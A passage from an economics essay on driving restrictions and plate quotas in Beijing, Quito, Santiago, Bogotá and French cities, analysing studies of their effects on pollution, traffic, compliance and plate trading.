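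Viard and Fu also compared monitoring stations at different distances from the ring roads. If cars were responsible for the improvement, pollution should have fallen most beside the busiest roads. Under the one-day ban, it fell by 14.1 per cent at the nearer stations and 11.6 per cent at the farther ones. This difference supports the claim that traffic played a part, but it is only 2.5 percentage points. The rest of the fall was common to both groups, so attributing it to the ban still depends on when it occurred.

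Timing is weak evidence of the ban's effect, because so much else changed in 2008. Besides the new subway lines, Beijing applied a stricter emission standard to new cars in March, fitted coal-fired power stations with cleaning equipment by the end of June and shut 40 heavily polluting plants in December.

Two difference-in-differences comparisons, covering four years on either side of 2008, help to separate the ban's effect from that of these measures. The first estimates the effect of the whole package by comparing Beijing with nearby Tianjin. Relative to Tianjin, Beijing's PM10 index fell by about 19 per cent in the first year and by 11 to 13 per cent over longer periods. The second compares weekdays with weekends, when the one-day ban did not apply. It attributes a fall of only 3 to 5 per cent to the ban, and the statistical evidence for this is weak. The raw averages also suggest that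 the ban explains only part of the fall. When PM10 was the main pollutant, the index fell by about 16 per cent on weekdays and about 10 per cent at weekends.

The weekend comparison could understate the effect if Friday's particles linger into Saturday or if people who give up driving on a weekday also drive less at weekends. Still, 3 to 5 per cent is more plausible than 21. It is also roughly what would result if a third to a half of the theoretical 10 per cent reduction took place.

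The difference matters for whether the ban was worth having. In 2013 Viard and Fu valued its health benefits at 1.1 to 1.4 billion yuan a year, assuming a 9 per cent fall in pollution. Against this they set 0.5 to 0.7 billion yuan of lost work, which they inferred from television ratings. During barred hours, self-employed people watched more television than before the ban, while employees with fixed hours did not, so some of the self-employed were apparently staying at home. If the health benefits shrink in proportion, a 3 to 5 per cent fall in pollution would be worth roughly 0.4 to 0.8 billion yuan, about the same as the cost. (Neither figure includes the time that lighter traffic saves.)

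### One car park and 730 cars

Estimates of cheating in Beijing vary even more widely. The city required all car parks to log number plates. Viard and Fu obtained the entry records for 27 June to 3 July 2010 from a central car park that served a shopping centre and an office tower. They used weekend entries to work out how often each digit normally appeared, then looked for barred digits on weekdays.

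Eight of the ten barred digits had a share of cars statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the other two had shares of 2.7 and 2.4 per cent. Most digits normally account for about a tenth of cars, so there was some cheating, but not much. Cars with no plate never made up more than 1.3 per cent of a day's entries.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Will a Driving Restriction Policy Reduce Car Trips?*, reached a very different result from a survey of 46,900 households in September and October 2010, in which each person described one day's travel. The researchers identified 730 cars that the ban covered on the day described. Of these, 349 (47.8 per cent) were driven during barred hours on trips that began or ended inside the Fifth Ring Road. Another 92 of the 730 owners had left home between 6 and 7 am, some probably to travel before the ban took effect, which is avoidance rather than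 evasion.

Both sets of figures come from the same year, when the same fines applied, so a change in the rules can't explain the gap. Location probably explains much of it. Police and cameras are most likely to catch offenders in the centre, and drivers going there have the best public transport. Wang and colleagues found that people were more likely to break the rule when they were going somewhere far from the centre or from a subway station. Figures from a central car park therefore overstate compliance across the city. The interviews in Mexico City's outlying neighbourhoods had the opposite bias.

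The two methods also count different things. Wang and colleagues report that some drivers borrowed plates from other cars. A car park log would record such a car as permitted, because the log identifies cars only by their plates. A household survey would count the trip as a violation if the driver reported it honestly.

The survey's 730 cars belonged to people who made a journey that day, so the sample appears to leave out owners who stayed at home. Including them would lower the rate of cheating. But the researchers counted only simple round trips, and they suspect that people who make several stops are more likely to break the rule. The true citywide rate is uncertain, but it must be well above the rate implied by the car park data.

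Roadside cameras that read plates can cover many more places than one car park, and they don't depend on what drivers admit. In *Effects of vehicle restriction policies*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) used a very large set of these camera records to compare two kinds of plate ban in Langfang, a city between Beijing and Tianjin. Traffic moved faster after the city tightened its ban, but the records also suggested substantial non-compliance. A ban can ease traffic even when many drivers break it, and this probably happened in Beijing too.

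### Rush hour in Quito

Quito's ban is easier to study because it applied only at certain hours and in certain districts. Carrillo and colleagues used hourly carbon monoxide readings from 2008 to 2012, taken at three monitoring stations inside the zone and two outside it. Vehicles produce more than 95 per cent of Quito's carbon monoxide, and the gas disperses quickly, so its level follows traffic closely from hour to hour.

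They first compared rush hours with other daytime hours at the stations inside the zone, and then compared rush hours inside the zone with rush hours outside it. Finally they combined the two in a triple difference:

effect = (ΔP_in − ΔO_in) − (ΔP_out − ΔO_out)

Here ΔP is the change in (log) pollution at peak hours after the ban began, ΔO is the change at off-peak hours, and the subscripts show whether the stations are inside or outside the zone. The first bracket removes the effect of anything that changed pollution in the centre all day, such as cleaner engines. Subtracting the second removes the effect of anything that changed rush hours across the whole city.

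The three methods gave reductions of about 10, 11 and 9 per cent. The published version, Carrillo, Malik and Yoo (2016), reports the same range of 9 to 11 per cent. The vehicles that the ban covered emitted about 58 per cent of the carbon monoxide in the metropolitan district, so removing a fifth of them would cut the total by about 11.5 per cent. A reduction of 9 to 11 per cent therefore implies that most drivers obeyed. A traffic count for the city government also recorded about 10 per cent fewer vehicles at peak hours in November 2010 than just before the ban, although it covered only five days in each period.

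Carrillo and colleagues also checked whether the ban had shifted traffic to other hours or places. Between the two rush hours, carbon monoxide inside the zone did not rise relative to the stations outside, and over the whole day from 6 am it fell by about 6 per cent, so drivers had not simply waited for the ban to lift. The stations outside the zone showed no sign of heavier traffic either. At Carapungo, less than two kilometres from the boundary, peak pollution fell by 3 per cent, probably because fewer people drove through on their way to the centre. At Guamaní, farther out, it did not change.

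Pollution inside the zone rose relative to pollution outside at night, especially between midnight and 3 am, and this remains unexplained. The ban is an unlikely cause, because few people would go out at that hour just because they couldn't drive at 8 am, and the same thing happened at weekends. The centre and the outskirts were probably diverging for some other reason, which makes the comparison between them less reliable. The comparison between hours inside the zone does not depend on the outer stations, and it gave almost the same result.

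The effect fell from about 11 per cent in the first 20 months to 8 per cent in 2012, but it lasted longer than the brief improvement that Gallego and colleagues found in Mexico City.

### Fines, second cars and what is left over

Carrillo and colleagues attribute Quito's success partly to strict enforcement. Police punished 55,000 violations in the first 13 months and another 40,691 in 2012. Beijing had more than 2,000 cameras and about 5,000 traffic officers, but its fine was a weak deterrent because police could impose it only once a day. A driver caught at eight in the morning could drive until the evening without being fined again, and a wealthy household could treat the fine as a small daily fee. This helps explain why so many of Beijing's drivers broke the rule and why the ban there achieved less than it could have.

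Enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico City also impounds cars and fines their owners heavily, yet its ban brought no lasting improvement in air quality. Quito's police had a smaller zone to watch for only six hours a day, which probably made each officer more effective. Quito's ban also applied during commuting hours, and commutes are harder to move to another day than shopping trips.

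It is harder to say whether second cars undermined the ban in Beijing. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which half of one-car families planned to buy a second to get around the rule, and they report that sales of cheap used cars doubled. But only about 2 per cent of the city's households owned more than one car in 2010, so few of those plans can have been carried out by then. Viard and Fu note that cars were still very expensive for most residents, whose average salary in 2007 was about $7,000 a year.

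At the end of 2010 Beijing limited the number of new cars, which made a second one hard to buy at any price. Within days it also allowed the police to repeat the fine every three hours. Yang and colleagues found that after these changes the ban's effect on traffic grew in the evening but not in the morning. Because the two measures began almost together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. But the ban had already eased congestion before 2011, so it did not need a limit on car purchases to work.

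Quito had no such limit, yet growth in registrations there slowed from 8.4 per cent in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2011 and 2 per cent in 2012, whereas the second-car hypothesis predicts a jump. These few yearly figures are no better than Mexico City's at isolating the effect of a ban, but they don't support the hypothesis. A driver who loses six hours a week also has much less reason to buy another car than one who loses 17.

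Even if everyone obeys a driving ban, traffic can return to its earlier level as a city grows richer and people buy more cars. If the number of cars rises by a quarter, removing one in five leaves as many on the road as before. Beijing had 26 per cent more vehicles in 2009 than in 2007. Its congestion index fell from 7.95 to 5.93 over those two years, but by 2010 it was back at 7.80. Cheating and extra cars bought to escape the ban may have contributed to the rise, but so did families buying their first car, which is neither avoidance nor evasion.

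## Santiago, Bogotá and Cali: exemptions for cleaner cars and for a fee

Quito and Mexico City tried to enforce their driving bans with heavy fines and by impounding cars. Cities can also offer legal exemptions that bring some public benefit. Santiago exempted cleaner cars in the early 1990s, and Mexico City did the same a few years later, so drivers could avoid the ban by buying a cleaner car. Cali and Bogotá sell exemptions, and Bogotá spends the money on public transport.

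### Catalytic converters in Santiago

Santiago's ban began in the winter of 1986, on days when officials expected dangerous pollution. By 1990 it ran every weekday from March to September, between 6:30 am and 8:30 pm, and kept a fifth of cars off the road each day. In 1992 the government required catalytic converters on all new cars driven in the city from 1993, and it exempted cars with converters from the ban. Hardly any car from 1992 or earlier had one. A 1993 car was therefore much more useful than a 1992 car in Santiago, but elsewhere in Chile it was only slightly newer.

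Barahona, Gallego and Montero (2019), in *Vintage-specific driving restrictions*, used this break to test whether the exemption changed which cars people owned. They compared the numbers of 1992 and 1993 models in 2006 road permits from 332 of Chile's 346 municipalities, allowing for income, population and other differences. If a municipality outside Santiago had one 1993 car for every 1992 car, a similar one in Santiago had about 3.3. (The paper's text has 3.46, but the estimate in its table works out to 3.3.) Other pairs of neighbouring model years showed little or no difference.

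In newspaper advertisements from 1988 to 2000, sellers of used cars asked about 7 per cent more for those with converters than age and quality would explain. A few Honda Accords from 1991 and 1992 already had converters, and sellers who mentioned this asked over 20 per cent more. All Accords from 1993 and 1994 had converters, and mentioning it made no difference to the asking price. The Accord samples are small, about 50 advertisements for each model year, but the higher prices suggest that the ban was enforced, since buyers would otherwise have had little reason to pay extra for an exemption.

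Permit records show that many of the 1992 cars missing from Santiago were being driven elsewhere in Chile. Barahona and colleagues estimate that the policy cut carbon monoxide from Santiago's cars by 20 to 27 per cent in 2006, assuming that it left the national fleet unchanged. Part of that pollution moved to the rest of the country, but a car's emissions do almost nine times as much harm in Santiago as they do elsewhere, so the total harm from carbon monoxide still fell by 15 to 21 per cent.

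### What a ban does to the car market

To compare kinds of ban, Barahona and colleagues built a model in which households choose which car to have and how far to drive it. Households that care most about quality take new cars, which later pass to households that care less and are eventually scrapped. The benchmark is a charge on every mile equal to the harm its pollution does. Such a charge would be worth a total of $433 per household over all future years.

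| Rule in Santiago | Benefit of travel per household | Cost of pollution per household | Gain, as a share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $5,580 | $1,112 | 0% |
| Uniform ban, no exemptions | $5,192 | $1,122 | −92% |
| Same ban, cars under 12 years old exempt | $5,543 | $1,006 | 16% |
| Total ban on cars 16 years or older | $5,491 | $801 | 51% |
| Pollution charge per mile | $5,379 | $477 | 100% |

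The uniform ban leaves pollution slightly higher than with no rule because it restricts trips by every car, new or old. People with new cars value their trips most, so demand for new cars falls furthest. Demand shifts to older cars, which become worth keeping for longer. A total ban on the oldest cars instead sends them out of the city and raises sales of new ones, but it harms a fairly small group of mostly poorer drivers whose cars are close to being scrapped.

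Nobody in this model buys a second car to get around the ban. Barahona and colleagues repeat the claim that Mexico City's ban led people to do so, but their argument for exempting cleaner cars doesn't depend on it.

The loss of 92 per cent is probably too large, because it is based on the assumption that a uniform ban makes every car a tenth less useful. Santiago's ban covered one day a week for 30 weeks, or 8.2 per cent of the year, but Barahona and colleagues estimate from the cars people chose that it made a restricted car only 3.2 per cent less useful. They suggest that drivers moved trips to other days, as drivers in Mexico City did. In the same proportion, a ban on one day a week all year would reduce a car's usefulness by less than 6 per cent. That would mean less harm to drivers, but it would not make the uniform ban any better at removing old cars.

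The model also leaves out congestion, where exemptions do least well.

### Clean cars in traffic

An exempt car takes up as much road as any other. As people replace their old cars, an exemption for cars built after a fixed date covers more of the fleet each year, and the ban has less effect on traffic. Santiago responded in March 2018 by ending the exemption for cars built before 2012.

In 2023 Santiago's ban ran from May to August and applied only to cars registered before September 2011, which made up 35 per cent of all cars. Each weekday it barred a fifth of these, or 6.9 per cent of the fleet. In *Impacts of vehicle restrictions on urban traffic speeds and transit ridership*, De Grange, Pezoa and Troncoso used millions of ride-hailing trips to compare speeds before and after the ban began, inside and outside its hours, and inside and outside its area. They found that traffic sped up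 by 3.3 to 4.2 per cent and buses by about 2 per cent, but public transport use did not rise.

The rule could have removed at most 7 per cent of cars, so a gain of about 4 per cent in speed is a reasonable result. De Grange and colleagues call it disappointing and blame low fines, weak enforcement and the tendency of people who drive every day to own newer cars.

Low-emission zones come closer to the total ban in the model, because they keep the most polluting vehicles out of part of a city altogether, whatever their plate number. German cities have had them since 2008, and ten French urban areas introduced them for passenger cars between 2017 and 2023. France sorts cars into classes by fuel and age, and each zone bans the dirtiest classes first.

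*The Impact of Low Emission Zones on Vehicles Fleet* (Garson, Malgouyres and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the French statistics office INSEE, compared these areas with similar ones that had no zone. Over five years the number of cars in the cleanest classes grew by 88.4 per cent in areas with zones, but the zones accounted for only 5.8 percentage points of that growth. The rest would have happened anyway as people replaced old cars. The zones also accounted for about five points of the much larger declines in two of the dirtier classes, and had no clear effect on the dirtiest cars. After two years, the policy had lowered nitrogen oxide emissions from residents' cars by 7 per cent.

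The zones changed which cars people bought but did little to make them replace their cars sooner. Many buyers adjusted before the rules took effect, since governments announced them years ahead, and did so even though enforcement was slight. Police across France issued about 2,300 fines for breaking zone rules in 2024, out of 26.5 million traffic fines, and many cities checked drivers without fining them. A buyer who plans to keep a car for ten years may care more about the rules in five years than about the chance of a €68 fine this week. If so, the effect depends on people believing that the rules will last. In 2025 the National Assembly voted to make the zones optional, but the change had not taken effect by August 2026.

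France also shifted some of its pollution elsewhere, as Santiago did. Garson and colleagues found that more-polluting used cars moved to less regulated areas. Fardella, Barahona and colleagues (2023), in *On the geography of vintage-specific restrictions*, likewise describe restricted cars leaving the area where a ban applies. A car probably does less harm after moving from a crowded basin to a small town, but it may do nearly as much as before if it only moves to the next suburb.

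China has used exemptions to promote sales of electric cars. From 2011 the national government called for exempting electric and other "new energy" cars from driving bans, and later documents made this a general principle. *Driving Restrictions Exemption and Sustainable Transportation in China* (2025) examined sales in 82 cities from 2011 to 2019 and found that the exemption raised sales of these cars, mainly battery-powered saloons from Chinese makers. The effect was stronger in cities with a general driving ban, and in those that also limited purchases of petrol cars.

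The researchers treat a ban on one day in every D as costing a petrol-car owner 1/(D − 1) of the price of another car, or a sixth of the price for a ban on one day in seven. Few people respond to a ban by buying a second car, so the formula probably overstates the cost. But someone already choosing between a petrol car and an electric one needs much less persuading than someone who would have to buy an extra car. A city that uses the exemption this way gets cleaner exhaust but loses some of the ban's effect on traffic while the exemption lasts.

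### Taking turns to pay

Charging for exemptions goes back to the transport engineer Carlos Daganzo. *A pareto optimum congestion reduction scheme* (Daganzo, 1995) described a hybrid of rationing and pricing that could benefit everyone even if drivers never got the toll money back. *Taking Turns* (Daganzo, 2000) gave a simple version, in which the city divides drivers into five groups, and each group pays a toll, say $10, on one weekday and drives free on the other four. Drivers who can't or won't pay give up driving on one weekday and get faster roads on the other four.

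In Daganzo's example, 15,000 people drive through a bottleneck each day, 3,000 from each of five groups. If half of the paying group stays away because of the toll, 13,500 cars remain, which may be few enough to end the queue. The example suggests that the outcome is less fair to the poor than to the rich, although Daganzo presents it as fair to both. Half of the 3,000 people due to pay are poor, but the poor make up 1,100 of the 1,500 who stop driving that day, including every poor driver whose trip is only moderately important.

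Basso, Montero and Sepúlveda (2021), in *A practical approach for curbing congestion and air pollution*, tested the scheme on a model of Santiago's commuters, divided into five income groups. In the model, poorer drivers were worse off, contrary to the promise that everyone gains, because they switched to public transport on their toll day and faster driving on the other days did not make up for it. They gained only if the city spent the toll revenue on public transport.

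With that condition, the most ambitious design in the model was also the best. Every car pays a fee each weekday, $10.60 in spring and summer and $8.30 in autumn and winter, when the oldest cars may not drive. Public transport fares fall by 70 per cent. Basso and colleagues estimate the net benefit at about $1.2 billion a year, or half a per cent of Chile's GDP. This design is a road toll with a seasonal ban on old cars, and it keeps little of the original system in which drivers take turns staying off the road.

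Daganzo's version also directly blocks drivers from using a second car to get around the restriction, because electronic tags tied to the owner's address would give all of a household's cars the same free days. The Colombian cities left this out and relied on the option to pay.

### Bogotá's fee

Cali has had a plate ban since 2002 and has let drivers pay a lump sum for an exemption since 2017. Bogotá began selling a six-month exemption in September 2020 and added monthly and daily ones a year later. The daily fee starts at about $8, rises with the car's value and pollution, and averages $8.80. In April 2022 the city sold somewhere between 25,000 and 61,000 exemptions a day. At that rate, they would bring in $59 million to $143 million a year, or 10 to 23 per cent of what the city spent on fare subsidies in 2021.

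To show how a fee can add traffic and still leave people better off, Montero and colleagues use a small model of identical drivers. A driver who makes x trips gets a benefit of x − x²/2, so each trip is worth a little less than the last. Each trip costs c in petrol and parking, plus γ times the total traffic in lost time. The number of trips people choose, and the number that would be best for them all, are

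chosen: (1 − c)/(1 + γ)  best: (1 − c)/(1 + 2γ)

Drivers ignore the delay they cause others, so there is more traffic than would be best. The model treats a plate ban as cancelling trips at random. Such a ban makes drivers better off only if γ is greater than 1, meaning congestion is so bad that the ideal policy would cut traffic by more than a third.

A fee for each trip can always improve on the ban. Suppose that c is 0, γ is 0.5 and the ban blocks half of all trips. With the unregulated city set at 100, and all revenue returned to drivers, the formulas give these results:

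| Rule | Traffic | Drivers' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 100 |
| Ban | 60 | 72 |
| Ban with the best exemption fee | 88 | 106 |
| Best charge on every trip | 75 | 113 |

The ban cuts traffic by more than is worthwhile. Letting drivers pay a fee for an exemption raises traffic by almost half, but the trips that return are the ones people value most. Charging for every trip is better still, because a ban with a fee lets unrestricted cars drive without paying.

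A lump-sum pass like Cali's works less well. Once drivers have bought it, they have no reason to skip their least valuable trips, so the pass brings back low-value trips along with high-value ones. In the model, it helps only when congestion is moderate.

For Bogotá, Montero and colleagues use a more detailed model, in which people differ in income and can also take the bus or work from home. They estimate that the daily fee is worth $42 million a year to the city, before subtracting $9 million for extra pollution. Middle-income residents gain $133 million because they can drive more often, while higher-income residents lose $117 million. Many higher-income residents already had a second car or could work from home on barred days, so the reform brought them only heavier traffic. Extending the fee to every car and every day would raise the total gain to $214 million.

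The size of the gain is much less certain than whether there is one. A 2023 draft of the same study put it at $222 million. The published version puts it at $42 million if an hour of travel time is worth 50 per cent of the hourly wage, and at $166 million if it is worth 30 per cent. Both versions also model a ban that applied only at rush hour. Bogotá's ban has run from 6 am to 9 pm since January 2022, so more trips now require the fee.

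### Second cars in Santiago and Bogotá

Both redesigns should make a second car less attractive, but there is little evidence that people were buying second cars in Chile and Colombia either. Barahona and colleagues examined Chilean household surveys from 1998 and 2006. Among households with at least one car, living in Santiago raised the chance of having another by 1.6 percentage points in 1998 and 1.0 in 2006, after adjusting for income and other differences. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 1998 estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be about four points, and by then drivers had been able to buy exempt cars for years. The surveys can't show what people did between 1986 and 1992, when no car was exempt.

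Bogotá is a better test. Its ban began in August 1998 and covered four plate digits each weekday, so every car was barred on two weekdays a week, at first only during rush hour. In February 2009 the city extended the ban to 14 hours a day, which raised each car's barred time from 12 to 28 hours a week, compared with 17 in Mexico City.

Bonilla (2019), in *The More Stringent, the Better?*, examined carbon monoxide, petrol consumption, car sales and registrations around both dates. Carbon monoxide did not fall in either phase, with some sign of a slight rise in the morning rush hour after the ban became stricter. Bonilla found only "mild evidence" that petrol use and car ownership grew. This is consistent with some households buying second cars, but the effect is weak given how much driving the rule banned.

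Bonilla's study also has no comparison city. Bonilla considered using one but decided that no other Colombian city was suitable, because the others differ in their cars, geography and weather, and had driving bans of their own. Any estimate of second cars that compares Bogotá with a smaller Colombian city has this problem. Montero and colleagues' comparison with Medellín, which they used to measure the effect of the fee, has it to a lesser degree, although they show that traffic in the two cities had mostly risen and fallen together before the pandemic.

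The fee is less likely to discourage a second car if a household often needs to drive on barred days. A driver in Bogotá who paid the average fee on every barred day would spend about $1,100 a year, roughly what the small-business owner in Mexico City paid for a second car. An old car might still be cheaper for that driver over several years, even with insurance and repairs. A driver who needed only one barred day a month would pay about $106 a year and have no reason to buy a car for it. Basso and colleagues argue that the option to pay removes the motive for a second car entirely unless the toll is extremely high. However, their model holds car ownership fixed and the Bogotá study leaves out new purchases, so neither tests whether drivers who could pay stopped buying second cars.

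## Beijing's number-plate lottery and the auctions in Shanghai and Singapore

A limit on the number of cars makes it much harder to get around a weekday driving ban by buying a second car. Beijing announced such a limit on 23 December 2010. From January 2011, anyone who wanted to add a car to the city's total needed a new number plate, and the city gave out about 20,000 plates a month by free lottery. Shanghai and Singapore also limit plates, but auction them.

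Before the first draw, many people who had planned to buy a car in the next few months bought one in the last week of December instead, according to Shanjun Li's *Better Lucky Than Rich* (2014). This avoidance was legal and put extra cars on the road before the quota began, but nobody could repeat it.

### Who gets a plate

The lottery covers new cars, used cars and cars brought in from other provinces, so buyers cannot avoid it by buying second-hand. Owners who scrap a car can transfer its plate to a replacement without entering the draw. At first, about 88 per cent of new plates went to private buyers and the rest to companies and other institutions. Non-residents could enter if they had paid income tax in Beijing for at least five years. Winners had six months (now twelve) to register a car and could not pass the plate to anyone else.

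Beijing's first draw offered 17,600 private plates to 187,420 people. The odds worsened quickly because losers stayed in the pool while new applicants joined. In 2014 the city cut the yearly quota by 40 per cent, according to a Reuters report by Shen and Takada, *New car plate restrictions fuel Beijing black market*. By June 2026 more than half a million families and 2.5 million individuals were competing for 9,600 plates that allow a petrol car, according to 吕 (2026), in *北京今年首次配置油车指标 超五成被“无车家庭”摇中*, a report for the China News Service.

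| Draw | New plates that year | Odds in one draw |
|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | About 240,000 | 1 in 11 |
| End of 2013 | About 240,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 2014 | 150,000 | 1 in 150 |
| June 2026, families | 180,000, mostly electric-only | 1 in 99 |
| June 2026, individuals | 180,000, mostly electric-only | 1 in 601 |

Beijing held monthly draws in 2011 but now holds only two a year for petrol plates. At the 2026 odds, a person applying alone would wait about 300 years on average.

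The queue is partly a result of the lottery itself. Entry is free and winning takes years, so it makes sense to apply long before needing a car. Liu, Li and Shen estimate that households enter at least four years earlier, on average, than they would if plates were unlimited. Entering early is within the rules, but it lengthens the wait for people who need a car now. The three economists attribute more than half of the total loss from the lottery to changes in when people enter.

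Beijing's overall quota is also much looser than the petrol draw suggests. The 2026 total includes 80,000 electric plates on top of the regular 100,000, and only 20,000 plates allow a petrol car (裴, 2026, *本周五北京今年首期油车指标“摇号”，分配一万个指标*).

### Counting families instead of drivers

Until 2021 the lottery treated each applicant separately, so some families had several cars while others, with two or three generations under one roof, had none. Caixin Global (2020) reported that people blamed this inequality for the illegal sale and rental of plates. Since January 2021, relatives have been able to apply together, provided that neither they nor their spouses have a car registered in Beijing. The current method is in 北京市人民政府's *《北京市小客车数量调控暂行规定》实施细则（2025年修订）* (2025), a set of rules from the municipal government. For a family that includes a married couple, the number of entries in the draw is

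entries = [2 × (applicant + spouse) + other relatives] × generations

In a family application, the main applicant gets two points and every other relative gets one, with extra points for earlier years of waiting. The formula doubles the couple's points, adds those of other relatives and multiplies the total by the number of generations. A couple with one child and no waiting points therefore gets (2 × 3 + 1) × 2 = 14 entries. If a grandparent joins the application, they get (2 × 3 + 2) × 3 = 24. A person applying alone gains only one extra entry for every two draws lost. In June 2026, families were about six times as likely to win as individuals. Families also receive 80 per cent of the electric plates that remain after the city sets aside those for organisations and commercial vehicles.

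The formula rewards people for adding relatives to an application, and the condition about car ownership gives couples a reason to divorce on paper. To deter both, the rules bar everyone named on a winning family application from applying again for ten years. A person who divorces a car owner must also wait ten years before joining a family application, unless the divorce took place before 2021.

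Allocating plates by household rather than by driver shares cars more evenly, but it penalises people who live alone. After Beijing proposed the change, one user of the social network Weibo asked, "so I don't deserve a car if I'm not married?"

A household can still get a second car after the change, because someone whose husband or wife owns a car can apply alone if none is registered in their own name. But a 1 in 601 chance is of little use to a household that wants a second car to get around the weekday ban.

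### Fewer cars, less driving

The lottery is another natural experiment because chance decides who wins. Winners and losers should be alike on average before the draw, except that the lottery favors those who have waited longest. If winners later own more cars and drive more than similar losers, the plate is the likely reason.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of vehicle ownership restrictions on travel behavior*, used this comparison to estimate that the lottery left Beijing with 14 per cent fewer cars than it would otherwise have had. The number of cars still grew, because the city issued new plates every month. *The Welfare Cost of Beijing's Lottery Policy* summarises their results and reports that the total distance driven also fell by about 15 per cent, with much less driving in the morning and evening rush hours.

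This is strong evidence that the limit worked. If losers could easily have obtained a car another way, winners would not have ended up with many more cars than losers. However, the data would overstate this gap if they missed cars that losers drove on rented or out-of-town plates.

The exact figures are less certain. *The Effect of Owning a Car on Travel Behavior* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the study, put the reduction at 20 per cent for cars but only 10 per cent for driving distance. The later version lowered the first estimate by almost a third and raised the second by half. The earlier version also found that owning a car had little effect on how far people travelled in total or how long it took them. It mainly affected how they travelled, as people without a car used buses and the metro more. Mexico City's ban, by contrast, brought no detectable rise in public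 transport use.

Car sales provide a rough check. Li compared Beijing with cities that had no limit and estimated that the lottery prevented more than a million new-car sales in 2011 and 2012, about a fifth of the nearly 5 million passenger vehicles then in the city. Some of those cars would have replaced old ones rather than added to the total, so the figure is consistent with a reduction of 14 per cent.

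### Finding hidden trades in car prices

A lottery winner who does not much want a car can make a lot of money by passing the plate to somebody who does. Buying, selling and renting plates are illegal, but Shen and Takada reported black-market prices of up to $33,000, almost twice the price of a Ford Focus.

Illegal deals leave no official record, so the economists Øystein Daljord, Guillaume Pouliot, Mandy Hu and Junji Xiao looked for signs of them in the prices of the cars people bought, a method they explain on the research website VoxChina. If the lottery picks buyers at random and winners use their own plates, Beijingers should buy fewer cars than before but the same mix of cheap and expensive ones. The average price of a new car in Beijing rose by about 20 per cent when the lottery began, while prices in nearby Tianjin and Shijiazhuang showed no similar jump. Dealers had not raised the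 prices of individual models, so people must have been buying more expensive ones.

In a simple example from the four economists, people in a city buy 60,000 cheap cars and 20,000 expensive ones before a lottery. The city then issues only 40,000 plates. A random draw should lead to sales of 30,000 cheap cars and 10,000 expensive ones, but people actually buy 10,000 cheap cars and 30,000 expensive ones. At least 20,000 plates must have passed from people who would have bought a cheap car to people who bought an expensive one. The sales figures would miss some trades, because a plate's buyer may choose the same type of car that the seller would have bought.

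Using a fuller version of this method, they estimate that at least 11 per cent of Beijing's new plates changed hands illegally. At the original quota, that would be about 26,000 plates a year.

New metro lines that opened in December 2010 could also have raised the average car price by leading poorer people in particular to give up buying a car. But prices did not jump when Beijing opened more lines in 2012, 2013 and 2014. Tianjin provides further support. It began to ration plates in January 2014 and sold 44 per cent of them by auction, which favours richer buyers. Its average car price then rose about as much as Beijing's had.

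The method also depends on people's tastes staying the same. A family that expects to win only one plate may choose a better car for it. People replacing an old car need no new plate and may be richer than first-time buyers, so the average price of cars sold would rise as replacement buyers made up a larger share of sales. Either change could look like illegal trading, so "at least 11 per cent" is a true minimum only if the estimate fully allows for both.

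Even if the estimate is right, most of these trades did not break the limit on cars, because a sold plate still puts only one car on the road. Driving may increase somewhat if the buyer drives more than the seller would have, but the city returns unused plates to the lottery, so somebody else would probably have used the plate anyway. The trade mainly gets around the rule about who gets a plate, which Beijing adopted for fairness.

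Daljord and colleagues suggest that a black market can do some good by moving plates to people who value them more. But they estimate that in Beijing, transaction costs, including the effort of finding a partner and the risk of legal trouble, consumed between 61 and 82 per cent of the gains. Legal resale would bring the same benefit with much less waste, though lottery winners would openly profit from a public handout.

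### Rented plates and paid marriages

In the most common deal, the winner rents out the plate. The car stays in the winner's name, but someone else pays for it and drives it. Li expected this to be rare because the legal owner is liable for traffic fines and for damage and injuries in an accident. The estimate of 11 per cent suggests it was more common than Li thought, but the liability helps explain why trading was so costly.

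Some companies handled such deals openly. In 2019 the website atzuche.com advertised an offer to people whose unused plates were about to expire. They could keep the plate and earn a steady income by buying a car that the company specified and renting it to the company. Formally, this is an ordinary car rental. The current rules ban renting, lending and selling plates, including disguised sales. The city can cancel the plate and the car's registration and refuse the holder's applications for three years.

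Corrupt officials were another source of plates. In 2015 a court sentenced the former head of Beijing's traffic bureau to life in prison for selling them. Such corruption threatens the quota more than private trading does, since an official may be able to issue plates that were never in the draw.

Until 2021, people could also get a plate through a sham marriage. Spouses could transfer a car and its plate to each other, so a seller could marry the buyer, transfer both and then divorce. Sixth Tone's *Beijing Residents Seek Shotgun Weddings to Obtain License Plates* cites a report by state broadcaster CCTV that online agents were arranging such marriages for as much as 160,000 yuan ($23,000). Zuo describes the same practice in *Drivers in Beijing get fake married for a licence plate* and notes that getting a plate legally could take up to nine years, even for an electric car. These reports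 show that sham marriages took place but not how many.

The marriage was legally valid, but paying for the plate was not allowed. The reform that took effect in 2021 made the scheme slower and riskier. A couple must now be married for at least a year before one spouse can transfer a car to the other, and the recipient must not already have a car registered in Beijing. Officials quoted by 环球网 (2020), a Chinese news site, also promised to withdraw plates obtained through paid marriages.

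The same reform reduced the supply of spare plates. Some people had acquired several cars before the lottery began, each with a plate they could renew or rent out. They can now renew only one plate. They can drive the other cars until they scrap them, or pass them to close relatives who have no car. These transfers don't weaken the limit, because they move cars between households without adding any.

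### Cars from outside Beijing

People can also get around the lottery by registering a car in a neighbouring province and driving it in Beijing. Unlike trading in plates, this adds a car outside the quota.

Beijing required cars with out-of-town plates to have a temporary permit and banned them inside the Fifth Ring Road during rush hours. Li thought these restrictions would prevent widespread use of out-of-town plates, but had no count of how many people used them. The restrictions kept an out-of-town car from fully replacing a local one, especially for commuters, but people who could travel at other times or lived farther out could still use one.

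In November 2019 Beijing partly closed this loophole by limiting the use of out-of-town cars, which its plate lottery doesn't cover. Each car can now get at most 12 permits a year to drive inside the Sixth Ring Road, each lasting up to seven days. That allows up to 84 days a year, enough for visitors and occasional trips but too few for someone who drives to work every day.

### Plates for the highest bidders

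Shanghai auctioned its first plate in 1986. Under the system that began in 2008, the city sells about 10,000 plates a month in a 90-minute online auction. Each person bids once in the first hour and can revise the bid twice in the last half hour, but only to within 300 yuan of the lowest bid that would currently win. Winners pay what they bid and have three months to buy a car. They can't transfer the car or the plate for a year after registration.

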